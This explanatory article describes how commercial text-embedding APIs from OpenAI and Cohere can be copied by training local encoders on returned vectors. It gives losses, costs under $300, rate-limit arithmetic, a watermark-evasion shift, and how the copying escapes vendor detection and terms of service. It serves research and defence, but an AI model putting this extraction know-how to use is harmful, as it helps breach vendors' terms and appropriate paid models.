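# Copying commercial text-embedding APIs and sentence encoders

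## What an embedding service sells and what copying it means

A text-embedding model, or encoder, turns a piece of text into a fixed-length list of numbers, called a vector or embedding. Texts with related meanings get nearby vectors. Search engines use embeddings to find documents that match a question in meaning even when the wording differs, and chatbots that answer from a company's own files usually run the same kind of search first. OpenAI, Cohere, Google and other vendors sell embeddings through an API. The customer's program sends text to the API and receives vectors, while the model stays on the vendor's machines.

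A customer who saves enough texts together with their vectors can train a local model to give nearly the same vectors. Security researchers call this model stealing or model extraction, while the same training is called distillation when nobody objects to it. Tamber, Xian and Lin (2024) copied the flagship embedding models of OpenAI and Cohere this way for under $300 each in *Can't Hide Behind the API*. The model being copied is the target model, the local imitation is the copy, and one text with its returned vector is a pair, which takes one query to obtain.

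### Searching by nearest vector

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show the mechanism. Suppose an encoder gives these vectors to three short texts:

| Text | Vector |
|---|---|
| How do I fix a flat tire? | (0.8, 0.6, 0) |
| Repairing a punctured bicycle tube | (0.6, 0.8, 0) |
| A recipe for lentil soup | (0, 0.6, 0.8) |

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. To compute it, multiply the numbers in matching positions, add up the products, and divide by the two vectors' lengths:

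cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

All three vectors above have length 1, so the division changes nothing. The tire question and the repair text score 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96, an angle of about 16 degrees. The tire question and the soup recipe score 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, about 69 degrees. The tire question and the repair text share no word except "a", so a keyword search would have had almost nothing to match.

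To build a search engine, the operator encodes every document once and stores the vectors. When a query arrives, the operator encodes it too, computes its cosine with the stored vectors and returns the documents with the highest values. *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) notes that cosine is the most common measure of closeness. For vectors of length 1, straight-line distance ranks the documents in the same order.

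The positions in a real embedding have no fixed meaning. Two encoders trained by different teams will generally give the same sentence unrelated vectors, even if both are excellent at search, so a query vector from one can't be used to search documents encoded by the other. This accounts for much of the appeal of copying and some of the difficulty.

### What the API returns

OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large turns each text into a vector of 3,072 numbers and accepts up to 8,192 tokens (words or pieces of words). Cohere's embed-english-v3.0 returns 1,024 numbers and accepts up to 512 tokens. Cohere also asks customers what the vector is for (a search query, a document to search, classification or clustering), and their answer can change the vector. OpenAI doesn't ask this, but its customers can shorten a vector by cutting numbers off the end, with some loss of quality.

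An embedding service reveals more per query than a service that classifies product reviews as positive or negative. The classifier returns one label, which gives at most one bit of information about how the model works. The embedding service returns the model's entire final output, which provides a target value for each of the vector's 1,024 or 3,072 positions when training a copy. A classifier's vendor can also withhold detail, for instance by hiding confidence scores. An embedding vendor has less room to do this, because customers are buying the vector and need all of it to build an index.

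A vendor could keep the vectors private by running the whole search itself and returning only documents, but those documents can still reveal which encoder it uses. Raelijohn and colleagues studied an attacker who sees only which documents come back, without ranks or scores, and compares them with what known encoders would retrieve from the same public collection. A few well-chosen queries are enough to identify which of these candidate encoders the system uses. If it is a commercial one, the attacker can open an account and buy vectors from it.

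### The attacker's position, and what counts as a copy

Tamber and colleagues assume an attacker who can only send texts and receive vectors. The attacker has no access to the target's weights (the learned numbers inside the network), architecture, training data or the values in its inner layers. They contrast this with earlier experiments in stealing sentence encoders by Dziedzic and colleagues, which assumed that the attacker knew the target's architecture and training data. A real attacker's knowledge falls between these two cases, since vendors publish a good deal about their models. Cohere, for example, has released its tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), which is the same type as that of BERT, a language model Google made public in 2018.

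Copying such a model could mean matching its vectors, matching its scores on tests, or recovering its weights. Success at one of these implies less about the others than one might expect.

Suppose a copy of the toy encoder moves every number one place to the right, with the last number going to the front. The tire question becomes (0, 0.8, 0.6), the repair text (0, 0.6, 0.8) and the soup recipe (0.8, 0, 0.6). The cosines between the copy's own vectors are the same as before, 0.96 for the repair text and 0.36 for the soup, so the copy will score exactly as well as the target on any search test. But if the copy's query vector is compared with documents that the target encoded, the repair text gets 0.64 and the soup recipe gets 0.96, so the search ranks the soup recipe first.

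A thief might deliberately shift the positions of the numbers in each vector to evade a watermark, a hidden pattern that a vendor adds to its vectors so that it can identify a copy trained on them. One of the evasions that Yang, Cheng and colleagues test in *RegionMarker* is a shift of all positions by 100 places. It defeated one of the four watermarks they compared, and accuracy on sentiment classification stayed at about 93 percent, the same as without the shift.

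Matching the target's vectors is therefore a stricter aim than getting good scores, but it allows query-only use, which good scores alone do not. In query-only use, the copy encodes queries while the documents keep the vectors the target gave them. This may be the main benefit for a company with a large collection already encoded by the vendor. However, a near match of vectors does not guarantee good scores. If two documents have cosines of 0.81 and 0.80 with a query, an error of 0.02 can swap their ranking, and in a collection of millions, a great many documents are that close together.

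Training on returned vectors does not recover the model's weights, because networks of quite different size and design can give similar outputs. The copies that Tamber and colleagues trained have 110 million or 340 million parameters, whatever the size of the targets, which the vendors have not disclosed. The closest work to weight theft that they cite is by Carlini and colleagues (2024), who used targeted queries to extract a single layer of transformer language models and determined the internal width of some of OpenAI's. Unlike distillation, which approximates what the whole model does, that attack recovers a small part of it exactly.

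### Measuring how good a copy is

A search test consists of a document collection, a set of queries, and human judgments of which documents are relevant to which query. The score that matters most in this field is nDCG@10, short for normalized discounted cumulative gain over the first ten results. Each result contributes its relevance, divided by a penalty that grows as one goes down the list:

DCG@10 = Σ relᵢ / log₂(i + 1), for ranks i = 1 to 10

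Here relᵢ is the judged relevance of the document at rank i, scored as 0 or 1 in the simplest case and on a graded scale otherwise. Dividing DCG@10 by its value for the best possible ordering gives nDCG@10, which researchers usually multiply by 100.

Suppose a query has three relevant documents and a system ranks them 1, 4 and 12. Rank 1 contributes 1/log₂2 = 1, rank 4 contributes 1/log₂5 ≈ 0.431, and rank 12 contributes nothing because it is outside the top ten, so the total is 1.431. A perfect system would rank them 1, 2 and 3, for a total of 1 + 0.631 + 0.5 = 2.131. The score is 1.431/2.131, or 67.1 out of 100. Moving the second document from rank 4 to rank 2 would raise the score to 76.5, but moving the third from 12 to 11 would not change it.

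Recall@100 is a cruder measure. It is the share of all relevant documents that appear anywhere in the first hundred results, so the system in the example gets a perfect score. It suits the many systems where vector search only produces a long list for a slower, more accurate model to reorder. However, the highest possible score can be low when a query has more than a hundred relevant documents. A typical query in TREC-COVID, a search test on coronavirus papers, has several hundred, and Cohere's own model has a Recall@100 of just 15.9 on that test despite an excellent nDCG@10 of 81.8.

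Sentence-similarity tests work differently. People rate pairs of sentences for closeness of meaning, the encoder supplies a cosine for each pair, and the Spearman correlation measures how well the two orderings agree. With n pairs and no ties it is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where dᵢ is the difference between a pair's two ranks. If people rank four pairs 1, 2, 3, 4 and the encoder ranks them 2, 1, 3, 4, the squared differences add up to 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Identical order gives 1, reversed order −1. Only order counts. An encoder whose cosines all lie between 0.7 and 0.9 can beat one that uses the whole range.

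A handful of public test collections come up again and again:

- MS MARCO is a set of about 8.8 million short web passages and 809,000 search queries, and researchers use it mostly for training. The TREC Deep Learning tests of 2019 and 2020 supply judged queries over the same passages, so they show how a copy does on familiar ground.
- BEIR gathers search tests from many fields, among them biomedicine, finance and fact-checking, and shows how an encoder does on material it did not train on.
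- MTEB, the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, covers classification, clustering and sentence similarity as well as search, and vendors quote it in their marketing. On its search portion OpenAI reports an average nDCG@10 of 55.4 for text-embedding-3-large and Cohere reports 55.0 for embed-english-v3.0.
- SentEval, from 2018, mostly checks how well a simple classifier performs when it gets sentence vectors as input. Tamber and colleagues regard it as an easy test from before BERT, and fault earlier theft experiments for leaning on it.

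### Why anyone would want a copy

Several of the motives that Tamber and colleagues list are those of an ordinary customer. A local model ends the per-token bill, answers without a round trip to a distant server, and can take further training on the owner's specialized material. It also keeps confidential queries in the building. (The texts used to make the copy do go to the vendor, but they can be public web passages.)

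A public encoder offers all of that without any copying, and good ones exist. Tamber and colleagues point to Arctic-Embed, a family of openly described encoders. One of them starts from the smaller version of BERT and scores 55.1 on the search portion of MTEB, level with both commercial models. So a customer starting from nothing gains little from copying a commercial model. Someone who already has millions of vectors from one vendor, or who needs the behavior of a particular model, has more to gain.

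The second group includes competitors and people who manipulate search rankings. Yang and colleagues worry that a rival could train on a provider's vectors and sell a similar service at a lower price, having avoided the expense of developing it. A manipulator with a local copy can inspect its internals, see how each change of wording moves a passage's vector, and adjust a spam passage until its vector is close to a popular query's. If the copy is similar enough to the target, the passage should also rank high in a search engine that uses the target.

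Dependence on the vendor is another reason. A collection of embeddings can be searched only while a model can still produce matching query vectors, and the vendor decides how long its model stays available. In April 2026 OpenAI emailed customers a list of older models it would shut down over the following months, which mistakenly included text-embedding-3-small, a cheaper model than text-embedding-3-large. In *Open Sourcing text-embedding-3-small after deprecation* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user asked the company to release the weights because changing models would mean re-embedding an entire history of data. Another had built the model into product flows. OpenAI wrote again to correct the mistake, and *Deprecation notice* (2026), the forum post with the original email, now opens with the correction.

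In *404 Not Found error for embedding-001 and text-embedding-004 via v1beta API* (2026), a thread on Google's developer forum, a user reported in February that two Google embedding models had stopped responding. A reply recommended a newer model and confirmed that Google had deprecated both. Vendors normally give warning. OpenAI keeps a deprecated model running until an announced shutdown date, and until then a customer could still collect pairs of texts and embeddings and train a copy to keep searching the old vectors. For most customers, this is probably not worth the trouble. Those who still have the original texts can re-encode them with another model, which is simpler and avoids the errors of an imperfect copy. A copy makes more sense as insurance when the texts are gone or the collection is enormous.

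### What the terms allow, and whether anyone has done it

OpenAI forbids customers to reverse engineer its services, and its May 2025 services agreement defines reverse engineering to include "model extraction or stealing attacks". A separate clause forbids using output to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's products. As an exception to this second ban, customers may use output to develop models that mainly categorize, classify or organize data, such as "embeddings or classifiers", provided they do not distribute the models or offer them commercially to third parties.

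Those clauses are hard to reconcile for a company that wants a private copy, because the exception applies to the ban on competing models but not to the ban on extraction. The company could argue that the exception covers an in-house encoder trained on OpenAI's vectors. OpenAI could reply that reproducing text-embedding-3-large from its outputs is extraction no matter who uses the result. The wording does not settle which reading is right. The position is much clearer if the company sells the copy or publishes its weights, since the exception would cover neither. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, records that a newer version of the agreement took effect on January 1, 2026, so the 2025 wording may no longer bind customers.

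Cohere's *Commercial SaaS Agreement* (2025) is stricter. It bars customers from using any output to build or train "a similar or competitive product or service", with no exception for embeddings, and it also bars benchmarking. Read literally, the benchmarking ban would rule out measuring the search quality of Cohere's model for a study like that of Tamber and colleagues, even without copying the model. In July 2026, Cohere (2026) put the same bans into its terms for customers who use its models through other companies' marketplaces. Those terms also prohibit use for the purpose of "understanding how to build" a competing model.

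A provider has to notice copying before it can enforce any of these restrictions. Cohere reserves the right to monitor use of its API and limit the number of calls, but a customer who encodes eight million passages to train a copy looks much like one who encodes them for search.

Tamber and colleagues copied live commercial embedding models as research, but they document no case of a company or criminal copying one for actual use. Yang and colleagues write of significant economic losses to providers, but they cite earlier research showing that such attacks work, not an incident. This lack of documented cases is weak evidence that nobody has done it, because the copy would run on private machines and, under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, most disputes with a customer go to arbitration, which seldom leaves a public record.

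## How a copy is trained on returned vectors

Tamber and colleagues copied two live commercial encoders, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large (3,072 numbers per vector) and Cohere's embed-english-v3.0 (1,024). They started each copy from BERT base (110 million parameters) or BERT large (340 million) and trained it on queries and passages from MS MARCO. Their 2024 study was revised and published through the NAACL computational linguistics conference in April 2025, and the revision added BERT large and a comparison of two training losses. A loss is a number that measures how wrong the copy's output is, and training changes the copy's weights to lower it. The batch sizes and similar settings below come from the 2024 version.

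### Collecting the pairs

The attacker sends each text to the API once and saves the vector that comes back. Tamber and colleagues first dropped MS MARCO passages that were just the beginning or end of a longer passage, which cut the collection from 8.8 million to about 8.4 million. They held back 400,000 passages and 100,000 queries to check progress, leaving roughly 8.7 million text-vector pairs for training. For smaller runs, they drew random samples of 100,000, 200,000 or 400,000 pairs, with queries and passages mixed.

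From then on, the attacker doesn't need the target. Training goes through the stored pairs up to 50 times for the full set and up to 150 times for the small samples, so 8.7 million queries can supply about 435 million comparisons between copy and target. If a run fails, or the attacker wants to try a different starting model, they can start again without paying for more queries. The main burden is disk space. At four bytes per number, 8.7 million OpenAI vectors take up about 107 gigabytes and the same number of Cohere vectors about 36.

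### From a text to a vector of the right length

Cohere's model can return different vectors for the same text depending on whether the customer labels it a query or a document, so the copy has to make the same distinction. Tamber and colleagues put "Query: " or "Document: " in front of each text. Without a prefix, the copy would produce only one vector for a text that has two correct ones, and the vector with the lowest average error would lie halfway between them. The copy could often infer the label from length, since queries are short, but a prefix is more reliable. Tamber and colleagues used the same prefixes for OpenAI's model, which doesn't distinguish queries from documents.

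The marks only have to separate queries from documents, and needn't match whatever Cohere's system does internally. Akram, Sturua and colleagues (2026), in *jina-embeddings-v5-text*, used the same two words to train an openly released encoder on vectors from Qwen3-Embedding-4B, a public model that accepts written instructions along with the text. Their copy received the marks, while the target received a general instruction about web search. This worked well enough for search, but they found it distinctly worse for clustering. For clustering, they trained again on vectors made with a clustering instruction. Tamber and colleagues trained only on query and document vectors, so their copies may imitate Cohere's model less well on classification and clustering, which have their own settings in its API.

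BERT splits the marked text into tokens and produces one vector per token in its last layer. Tamber and colleagues average these vectors. For BERT base the average has 768 numbers, too few to compare with either target, so they add a linear layer: a grid of learned weights in which each output is a weighted sum of all the inputs. If the text has m tokens with last-layer vectors h₁ to hₘ, and W is the grid of weights, the copy's vector s is

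h = (h₁ + … + hₘ) / m

s = Wh / ‖Wh‖

The division in the second line scales the vector to length 1, as both vendors do with theirs. W needs about 2.4 million weights to turn 768 numbers into OpenAI's 3,072, about 2 percent as many as BERT base has. These weights are trained together with the rest of the network.

### The cosine loss

With the copy's vector and the target's vector now the same length, the comparison is simple. For a batch of n texts, with tᵢ the target's vector for text i and sᵢ the copy's, the cosine loss is

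L = 1 − (1/n) Σ (tᵢ · sᵢ) / (‖tᵢ‖ ‖sᵢ‖)

It is 0 when every vector from the copy points the same way as the target's, and 1 when they are at right angles on average.

Some work on copying encoders uses squared distance instead, which sounds like a different aim. For vectors of length 1 it isn't:

‖s − t‖² = ‖s‖² + ‖t‖² − 2 s · t = 2 − 2 cos(s, t)

If s = (0.6, 0.8) and t = (0.8, 0.6), their cosine is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. Their squared distance is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08, which equals 2 − 2 × 0.96. The cosine loss is 1 − 0.96 = 0.04, half the squared distance. This ratio holds for every pair of unit vectors, so lowering one lowers the other.

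The loss also gives the direction of the correction, which is the part of t at right angles to s. Here that is t − 0.96s = (0.224, −0.168), so the first number should rise and the second should fall. Adding half of this vector to s and scaling the result back to length 1 gives about (0.705, 0.709), whose cosine with the target is 0.99. The training program can only change the output through the network's weights. It works backward through the network to find how each weight affected the output, then changes all the weights slightly so that the vectors for the whole batch move closer to their targets. The same weights produce the vectors for every other text, so training on web passages can improve the copy's output for a text it has never received.

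Tamber and colleagues used batches of 575 texts, chosen to fill the memory of one graphics processor. One pass through the full set takes about 15,000 updates, and 50 passes take about 750,000. To keep the network from memorizing the training pairs, they used a common method, randomly switching off 10 percent of its internal values at each step. They found this most useful when pairs were scarce. They kept the saved version of the copy with the lowest loss on the held-back pairs. Those pairs also come from MS MARCO, so this choice favors a copy that is accurate on short web texts. They warn that their copies may do poorly on much longer documents.

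This training changes an ordinary language model a great deal. *MoganBert-TR* (2026) measured a Turkish model before and after the training. The model had previously learned only to predict words. Its developers used a cosine loss and enlarged its vectors from 768 numbers to 3,072 to match a public target. Before training, the vectors were crowded into a narrow cone, with a typical cosine of 0.98 between them. Training lowered that cosine to 0.085 and raised average nDCG@10 on ten search tests from 23.6 to 59.3. Some of the drop in cosine probably came from a small extra term in the loss that directly penalizes crowding.

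### Why a vector teaches more than a label

A returned vector gives the attacker a value for every position, and it can be compared with every other vector the attacker has. With 100,000 stored vectors, the attacker can compute the target's cosine similarity for any of about five billion pairs of texts, while 100,000 labels show only which texts fall into the same class. The numbers in a vector are not independent, so 1,024 of them carry less information than 1,024 independent numbers would.

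Dziedzic, Dhawan and colleagues (2022), in *On the Difficulty of Defending Self-Supervised Learning against Model Extraction*, suggested that this richer output makes encoders easier to steal than classifiers. They worked with image encoders, which turn pictures into vectors, and used 9,000 queries to copy one trained on 50,000 small photographs. A simple classifier built on the copy's vectors was right 76.9 percent of the time, compared with 79.0 percent for one built on the original encoder's vectors.

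Sha, He and colleagues tested this more directly in *Can't Steal?*. Their targets had trained on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They trained one copy on the vectors and another on the predicted labels of a classifier built on the same encoder, and measured agreement, the share of test images to which the copy and the target assign the same class. When the attacker's queries were also CIFAR10 photographs, agreement was 78.5 percent with vectors and 71.2 percent with labels. When the queries were pictures of house numbers, it was 50.7 percent with vectors and only 19.2 percent with labels. The classifier has to assign even a house number to an animal or vehicle class, and a copy learns very little from a label like "truck". The vector still records how the encoder responds to shapes and colors. Copiers of commercial text encoders should benefit from vectors in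 the same way, because they don't know the target's training data and have to use public text.

### Comparing texts with one another

The cosine loss treats each text separately. Sha and colleagues argue that this wastes information, because the vectors of other examples can serve as anchors that help to locate each new one. Their alternative is a contrastive loss, which rewards the copy for being close to the target's vector for the same example and far from the vectors for all other examples in the batch. For example i it is

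ℓᵢ = −log [ exp(cos(sᵢ, tᵢ)/τ) / ( Σₖ exp(cos(sᵢ, tₖ)/τ) + Σₖ≠ᵢ exp(cos(sᵢ, sₖ)/τ) ) ]

The first sum runs over the target's vectors for the whole batch, and the second over the copy's own vectors for the other examples. The attacker chooses the temperature τ. A small τ concentrates nearly all of the gradient on the few closest examples, while a large τ spreads it over the whole batch.

Tamber and colleagues compared this contrastive loss with the cosine loss on text. The copy averaged 52.1 nDCG@10 with the cosine loss, and 47.1 or 21.2 with the contrastive loss, depending on the temperature. They used only 100,000 pairs, one target and two temperatures. Because changing the temperature moved the score by 26 points, a third value might have closed the gap. The result is a good reason to start with the cosine loss, which has no temperature to set, but it doesn't show that contrastive training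 must be worse.

However, contrastive loss is likely to cause trouble when the aim is to match vectors, because it can fall when the copy moves two texts apart that the target places close together. For example, in the toy encoder, the vectors for the tire question and the repair text have a cosine of 0.96. If these two texts make up the whole batch and τ is 0.1, a copy that reproduces both vectors perfectly has a contrastive loss of 0.85. Turning the copy's vector for the tire question 10 degrees away from the repair text lowers the average loss to 0.66, although the copy has become less accurate. The cosine loss would have risen from zero. The distortion should be milder in a batch of several hundred random passages, because most of them have little in common. We can't tell from Tamber and colleagues' scores how much of the gap this distortion causes.

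Other experiments also compare direct matching of each vector to contrastive training. In the most similar one, Jiang (2026, *One Model Is Enough*) trained a small add-on to convert a chatbot's internal state into the query vector that a separate encoder would have produced. The table gives the scores on a scale of 0 to 100. Direct matching uses the cosine loss in the two text experiments and squared error in the two image experiments.

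| Experiment | Measure | Direct matching | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamber and colleagues, text | Average nDCG@10 | 52.1 | 47.1 and 21.2 |
| Jiang, text | Recall@10 | 56.7 | 49.8 |
| Dziedzic and colleagues, images | Accuracy on CIFAR10 | 75.5 | 75.5 and 76.9 |
| Sha and colleagues, images | Agreement on CIFAR10 | 47.9 | 84.1 |

The two scores for Dziedzic and colleagues come from different contrastive losses. The figures for Sha and colleagues come from one of their more favorable cases, in which the attacker's query photographs came from a different collection than the target's training images. When the queries and training images both came from CIFAR10, the advantage of contrastive training was only 5.5 points for one of their targets.

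So direct matching did better on text, while contrastive training did as well or better on images. The experimental setup may explain some of this difference. Unlike their plain attack, Sha and colleagues' contrastive attack randomly alters each image in two ways and sends one version to the target and the other to the copy. Their squared-error formula also does not scale vectors to length 1, so it penalizes differences in length that the contrastive loss ignores. Any of these changes could have contributed to the gain on images. Tamber and colleagues describe no alteration of their texts, and an attacker who made new alterations on every pass would have to pay for new queries each time.

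The tests also differ. The image experiments judge a copy by training a classifier on its vectors, which can succeed whenever the classes are well separated, regardless of where the copy places them. Dziedzic and colleagues report copies that outscore the target on this test, by 69.6 percent to 65.1 percent on pictures of house numbers. A search engine uses the cosines between vectors directly, and if the copy encodes only the queries, its vectors must also be compatible with the target's. Jiang tested this case, with queries from the add-on and documents from the original encoder.

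More recent work on searching page images supports the cosine loss. *NanoVDR* (Liu, Zhang and Xiao, 2026) used a large public model to encode images of document pages and trained small text-only copies to encode the queries. It compared six losses with three starting models on 22 search tests, and cosine matching consistently beat the contrastive losses and the losses based on how the target ranks documents. Cosine matching also needed less data from the target, because it requires only the target's vectors for the training queries, while a ranking loss requires its vectors for documents. A customer who wants a copy only for encoding queries could therefore buy vectors for just the queries, which are much shorter than passages.

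Adding a contrastive term to the cosine loss may help a little. It raised Jiang's Recall@10 from 56.7 to 58.2, but with one dataset of 2,189 searches, split between training and testing, that difference could easily be chance. The 6.9-point lead of cosine over contrastive training alone is less likely to be chance, although Jiang used batches of only 16 examples, which is few for a loss that depends on comparisons within the batch. *DistilVDR* (2026), another study of page images, added a contrastive term in a final round of training and found no gain at any weight. All of its runs started from a copy that already matched the target, so it has little bearing on which loss would do better from scratch.

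Akram and colleagues report a clearer benefit from using both, but they use the contrastive term differently, to bring a query close to a document that answers it. This adds information about relevance that does not come from the target. An attacker who cares more about search quality than about matching the target could do the same with MS MARCO, which includes relevance judgments. The resulting encoder might be better at search but less compatible with documents that the vendor has already encoded.

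### Using the shorter vector directly

The linear layer makes the copy's vectors comparable with the target's during training. A copy that will encode both queries and documents doesn't need it afterward. Tamber and colleagues tested this by removing the layer and searching with the shorter, averaged vector h. For the copy of Cohere's model, average nDCG@10 was 55.3 without the layer and 55.4 with it. For the copy of OpenAI's, it was 53.8 without the layer and 53.3 with it.

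This works because a linear layer can't add information. Each of its 3,072 outputs is a weighted sum of the same 768 inputs, so any difference between two texts in the output was already present in the input. But the layer can change the cosines by giving some directions more weight than others. A layer that turns (a, b) into (a, 0.6b, 0.8b) preserves lengths and angles, so the vectors (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) keep their cosine of 0.96. If the layer instead turns (a, b) into (a, b, b), it counts the second number twice, and the cosine becomes 0.964. Such a small shift can reorder documents that were nearly tied, but judging by the scores, these changes seem to have roughly cancelled out.

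Without the layer, an index of a million documents takes 3.1 gigabytes, with 768 numbers per vector, instead of 12.3 gigabytes with OpenAI's 3,072. If the copy embeds only queries, the layer has to stay, because a query vector of 768 numbers can't be compared with document vectors of 3,072. The shortcut also depends on the layer being linear. Liu and colleagues use two layers with a nonlinear function between them, so the angles between vectors could differ much more before and after those layers.

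Accuracy is limited for the same reason. A copy built on BERT base can reach only a 768-dimensional subspace of the 3,072-dimensional space containing OpenAI's vectors, however long its output is. If OpenAI's vectors vary along more than 768 directions, training cannot make the copy reproduce them exactly. A copy built on BERT large can cover up to 1,024 dimensions, and BERT large's vectors are already as long as Cohere's.

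Shortening the target's vectors instead would avoid the extra layer. Akram and colleagues tried projecting them down to the copy's length and found this less effective than enlarging the copy's vectors. Another option is to train the copy to reproduce the target's pattern of similarities between queries and documents, rather than the individual numbers in its vectors. *Giga-Embeddings* (2026) describes this training for a small encoder and notes that the two models can then have vectors of any length. But the copy that shifts every number one place to the right would score perfectly under that loss and still fail in query-only use.

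The linear layer also allows one copy to learn from two vendors' models. Tamber and colleagues joined each Cohere vector to the OpenAI vector for the same text, which gave a target of 4,096 numbers. Because both parts have length 1, the cosine between two joined vectors is the average of Cohere's cosine and OpenAI's. In the 2024 version, a copy trained on the joined vectors scored slightly better in search than a copy of either model alone.

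### What the authors disclosed

More than a month before they posted the study, Tamber and colleagues told Cohere and OpenAI that the copying had worked. They did not release the trained copies or their code, though they offer access to researchers who ask. They published because they believed nobody could begin to work on defenses without knowing that the theft is accurate and cheap.

Withholding the copies matters more than withholding the code, because releasing them would have given anyone free approximations of two paid products. The training method can be described on a page and uses standard tools, and Liu and colleagues have since published code for very similar training, with a public model as the target. With both the copies and the code withheld, an outside researcher who wants to check the scores has to either request access or buy the vectors and train the copies again.

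## What a copy costs in queries and dollars

Repeating this training requires buying vectors from the vendor and renting a graphics processor (GPU). Tamber and colleagues estimated that the vectors cost about $88 from OpenAI and $68 from Cohere. In the 2025 version of their study, training took 104 GPU hours for BERT base and 268 for BERT large, which comes to $77 and $198 at $0.74 an hour. The most expensive combination, OpenAI's vectors with BERT large, costs $286, so they put the total at under $300.

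The 2024 version put the total cost of a copy at around $200, and at most $216 before taxes. The full training took 98 hours on an A100, a data-center GPU that rented for $1.30 an hour.

| Version and size of copy | GPU rent | Total for Cohere's model | Total for OpenAI's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, 110 million parameters | 98 hours at $1.30 = $127 | $195 | $215 |
| 2025, BERT base (110 million) | 104 hours at $0.74 = $77 | $145 | $165 |
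| 2025, BERT large (340 million) | 268 hours at $0.74 = $198 | $266 | $286 |

The cost of a copy of the same size fell by $50 between the two versions because Tamber and colleagues priced GPU time 43 percent lower. The headline figure rose because they added a larger copy.

### From dollars back to tokens

At the time of the study, OpenAI charged $0.13 per million tokens and Cohere charged $0.10, so $88 bought 677 million tokens from OpenAI and $68 bought 680 million from Cohere. The two companies split text into tokens differently, so the similar totals suggest that Tamber and colleagues applied one token count to both prices. The actual bills might differ slightly.

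The tokens cover about 9.2 million texts, of which 8.7 million were for training and 500,000 were held back to check progress. Each text averages about 74 tokens, or a few lines of prose. If a query averages 10 tokens, the 809,000 queries total about 8 million tokens and cost about $1 at OpenAI's price, and the passages cost the other $87. A customer who trained only on queries, as Liu and colleagues did for page images, would pay almost nothing for vectors. Tamber and colleagues always trained on queries and passages together, so they don't show how well training on queries alone would work for OpenAI's model.

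Short passages keep the bill low, as Tamber and colleagues acknowledge. Encoding the same 9.2 million texts at 512 tokens each, the most that Cohere's model accepts, would cost $471 with Cohere and $612 with OpenAI. At OpenAI's limit of 8,192 tokens, it would cost about $9,800. Someone who needs a copy for long documents could therefore encode only about 83,000 documents of the maximum length with OpenAI for $88. Training on them would also take more GPU time per text and require a different starting model, because BERT accepts at most 512 tokens.

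Because the attacker reuses the saved vectors, repeated passes through the data add only GPU time. If the attacker instead altered the texts before each of 50 passes, they would need to buy new vectors every time and would pay OpenAI about $4,200 in total.

Collecting the vectors doesn't take long either. OpenAI's *text-embedding-3-large* page lists the rate limits for each customer tier. Customers one tier above the free one can send a million tokens a minute, enough to encode the whole set in a little over 11 hours. They are also limited to 5,000 requests a minute, but a request can hold many texts, and three per request would be enough to keep that pace. On the highest tier, which allows 10 million tokens a minute, the job takes 68 minutes. A limit strict enough to prevent this would also prevent ordinary customers from encoding a large collection.

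### How quality grows with the number of pairs

Tamber and colleagues also trained copies on smaller random samples. The table gives nDCG@10 averaged over the two TREC Deep Learning tests, which use MS MARCO passages. All these copies started from BERT base. The vector costs are based on 74 tokens per text and exclude the held-back texts.

| Training pairs | Cohere vectors | Copy of Cohere's model | OpenAI vectors | Copy of OpenAI's model |
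|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $0.74 | 67.5 | $0.96 | 59.4 |
| 400,000 | $3 | 69.8 | $4 | 64.9 |
| 8.7 million | $64 | 71.4 | $83 | 68.6 |
| The service itself | | 71.1 | | 71.7 |

The first few dollars buy most of a copy's quality. Increasing the data from 100,000 to 400,000 pairs adds 5.5 points to the OpenAI copy's score, or about 2.8 per doubling. Increasing it further to 8.7 million pairs adds only 3.7 points, or 0.8 per doubling. The Cohere copy gains about 1.2 points per doubling at first and 0.4 later. Its final score is 0.3 points above the service's own, a difference that means little because the two tests have fewer than a hundred judged queries in total.

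OpenAI's model takes many more pairs to copy than Cohere's. A copy trained on all 8.7 million pairs scores about midway between the Cohere copies trained on 100,000 and 400,000. Tamber and colleagues suspect that Cohere's model was built from BERT, which would make it easier to copy with a BERT model.

Extra pairs help much less on unfamiliar material. The 2024 version has scores for five BEIR tests, which cover coronavirus papers, nutrition, scientific claims, citations and arguments. For copies that encode both queries and documents, going from 100,000 to 400,000 pairs had these effects:

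| Copy | Average gain, two MS MARCO tests | Average gain, five BEIR tests |
|---|---|---|
| Cohere's model | 3.9 | 1.0 |
| OpenAI's model | 6.0 | 0.6 |

The OpenAI copy even got worse on the coronavirus papers, dropping from 63.1 to 58.0, though some of the drop may be chance because that test has only 50 queries. Still, the averages suggest that much of what the copy learns from more web passages is specific to web passages. An attacker interested in a particular field would probably do better to spend some of the $88 on texts from that field. Tamber and colleagues expect more varied texts to help, but they didn't test this.

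The number of pairs also matters more for query-only use of OpenAI's model. In the 2024 version, the copy trained on 100,000 pairs averaged 58.5 on the two MS MARCO tests when it encoded both queries and documents, and 55.7 when it encoded only the queries and searched OpenAI's own document vectors. Tamber and colleagues suggest that with so little data, the copy's query vectors don't line up well with OpenAI's document vectors. The copy's errors can partly cancel out when it encodes both sides, but not when the document vectors are OpenAI's. Cohere's model was easier to match. Even with 100,000 pairs, its copy scored slightly higher in query-only use (67.0) than when it encoded everything (65.9). A customer who wants to keep searching a large collection that OpenAI has already encoded therefore has more reason to pay for extra pairs.

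### A copy for about five dollars

The smallest run costs a little over $5. Its 100,000 texts contain about 7.4 million tokens, which cost less than $1 from either vendor. Training took about 6 GPU hours, or $4.44 at the 2025 rate. Tamber and colleagues don't report a price for this run, so the total is calculated from the figures they give.

The $5 doesn't include vectors for the 500,000 held-back texts that Tamber and colleagues used in every run to choose the best saved version of the copy. In the smallest run, this held-back set was five times as large as the training set. Its vectors would add another $3 to $5. An attacker on a budget could hold back only 5,000 texts, for about 5 cents, because the average loss over that many is precise enough to tell when the copy has stopped improving.

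On the two MS MARCO tests, the cheapest copy of Cohere's model reaches 95 percent of the original's score, and the cheapest copy of OpenAI's reaches 83 percent. The OpenAI copy isn't worth even $5 to someone who only wants good search, because better public encoders are free. It could still help someone study roughly how OpenAI's model responds to different wordings.
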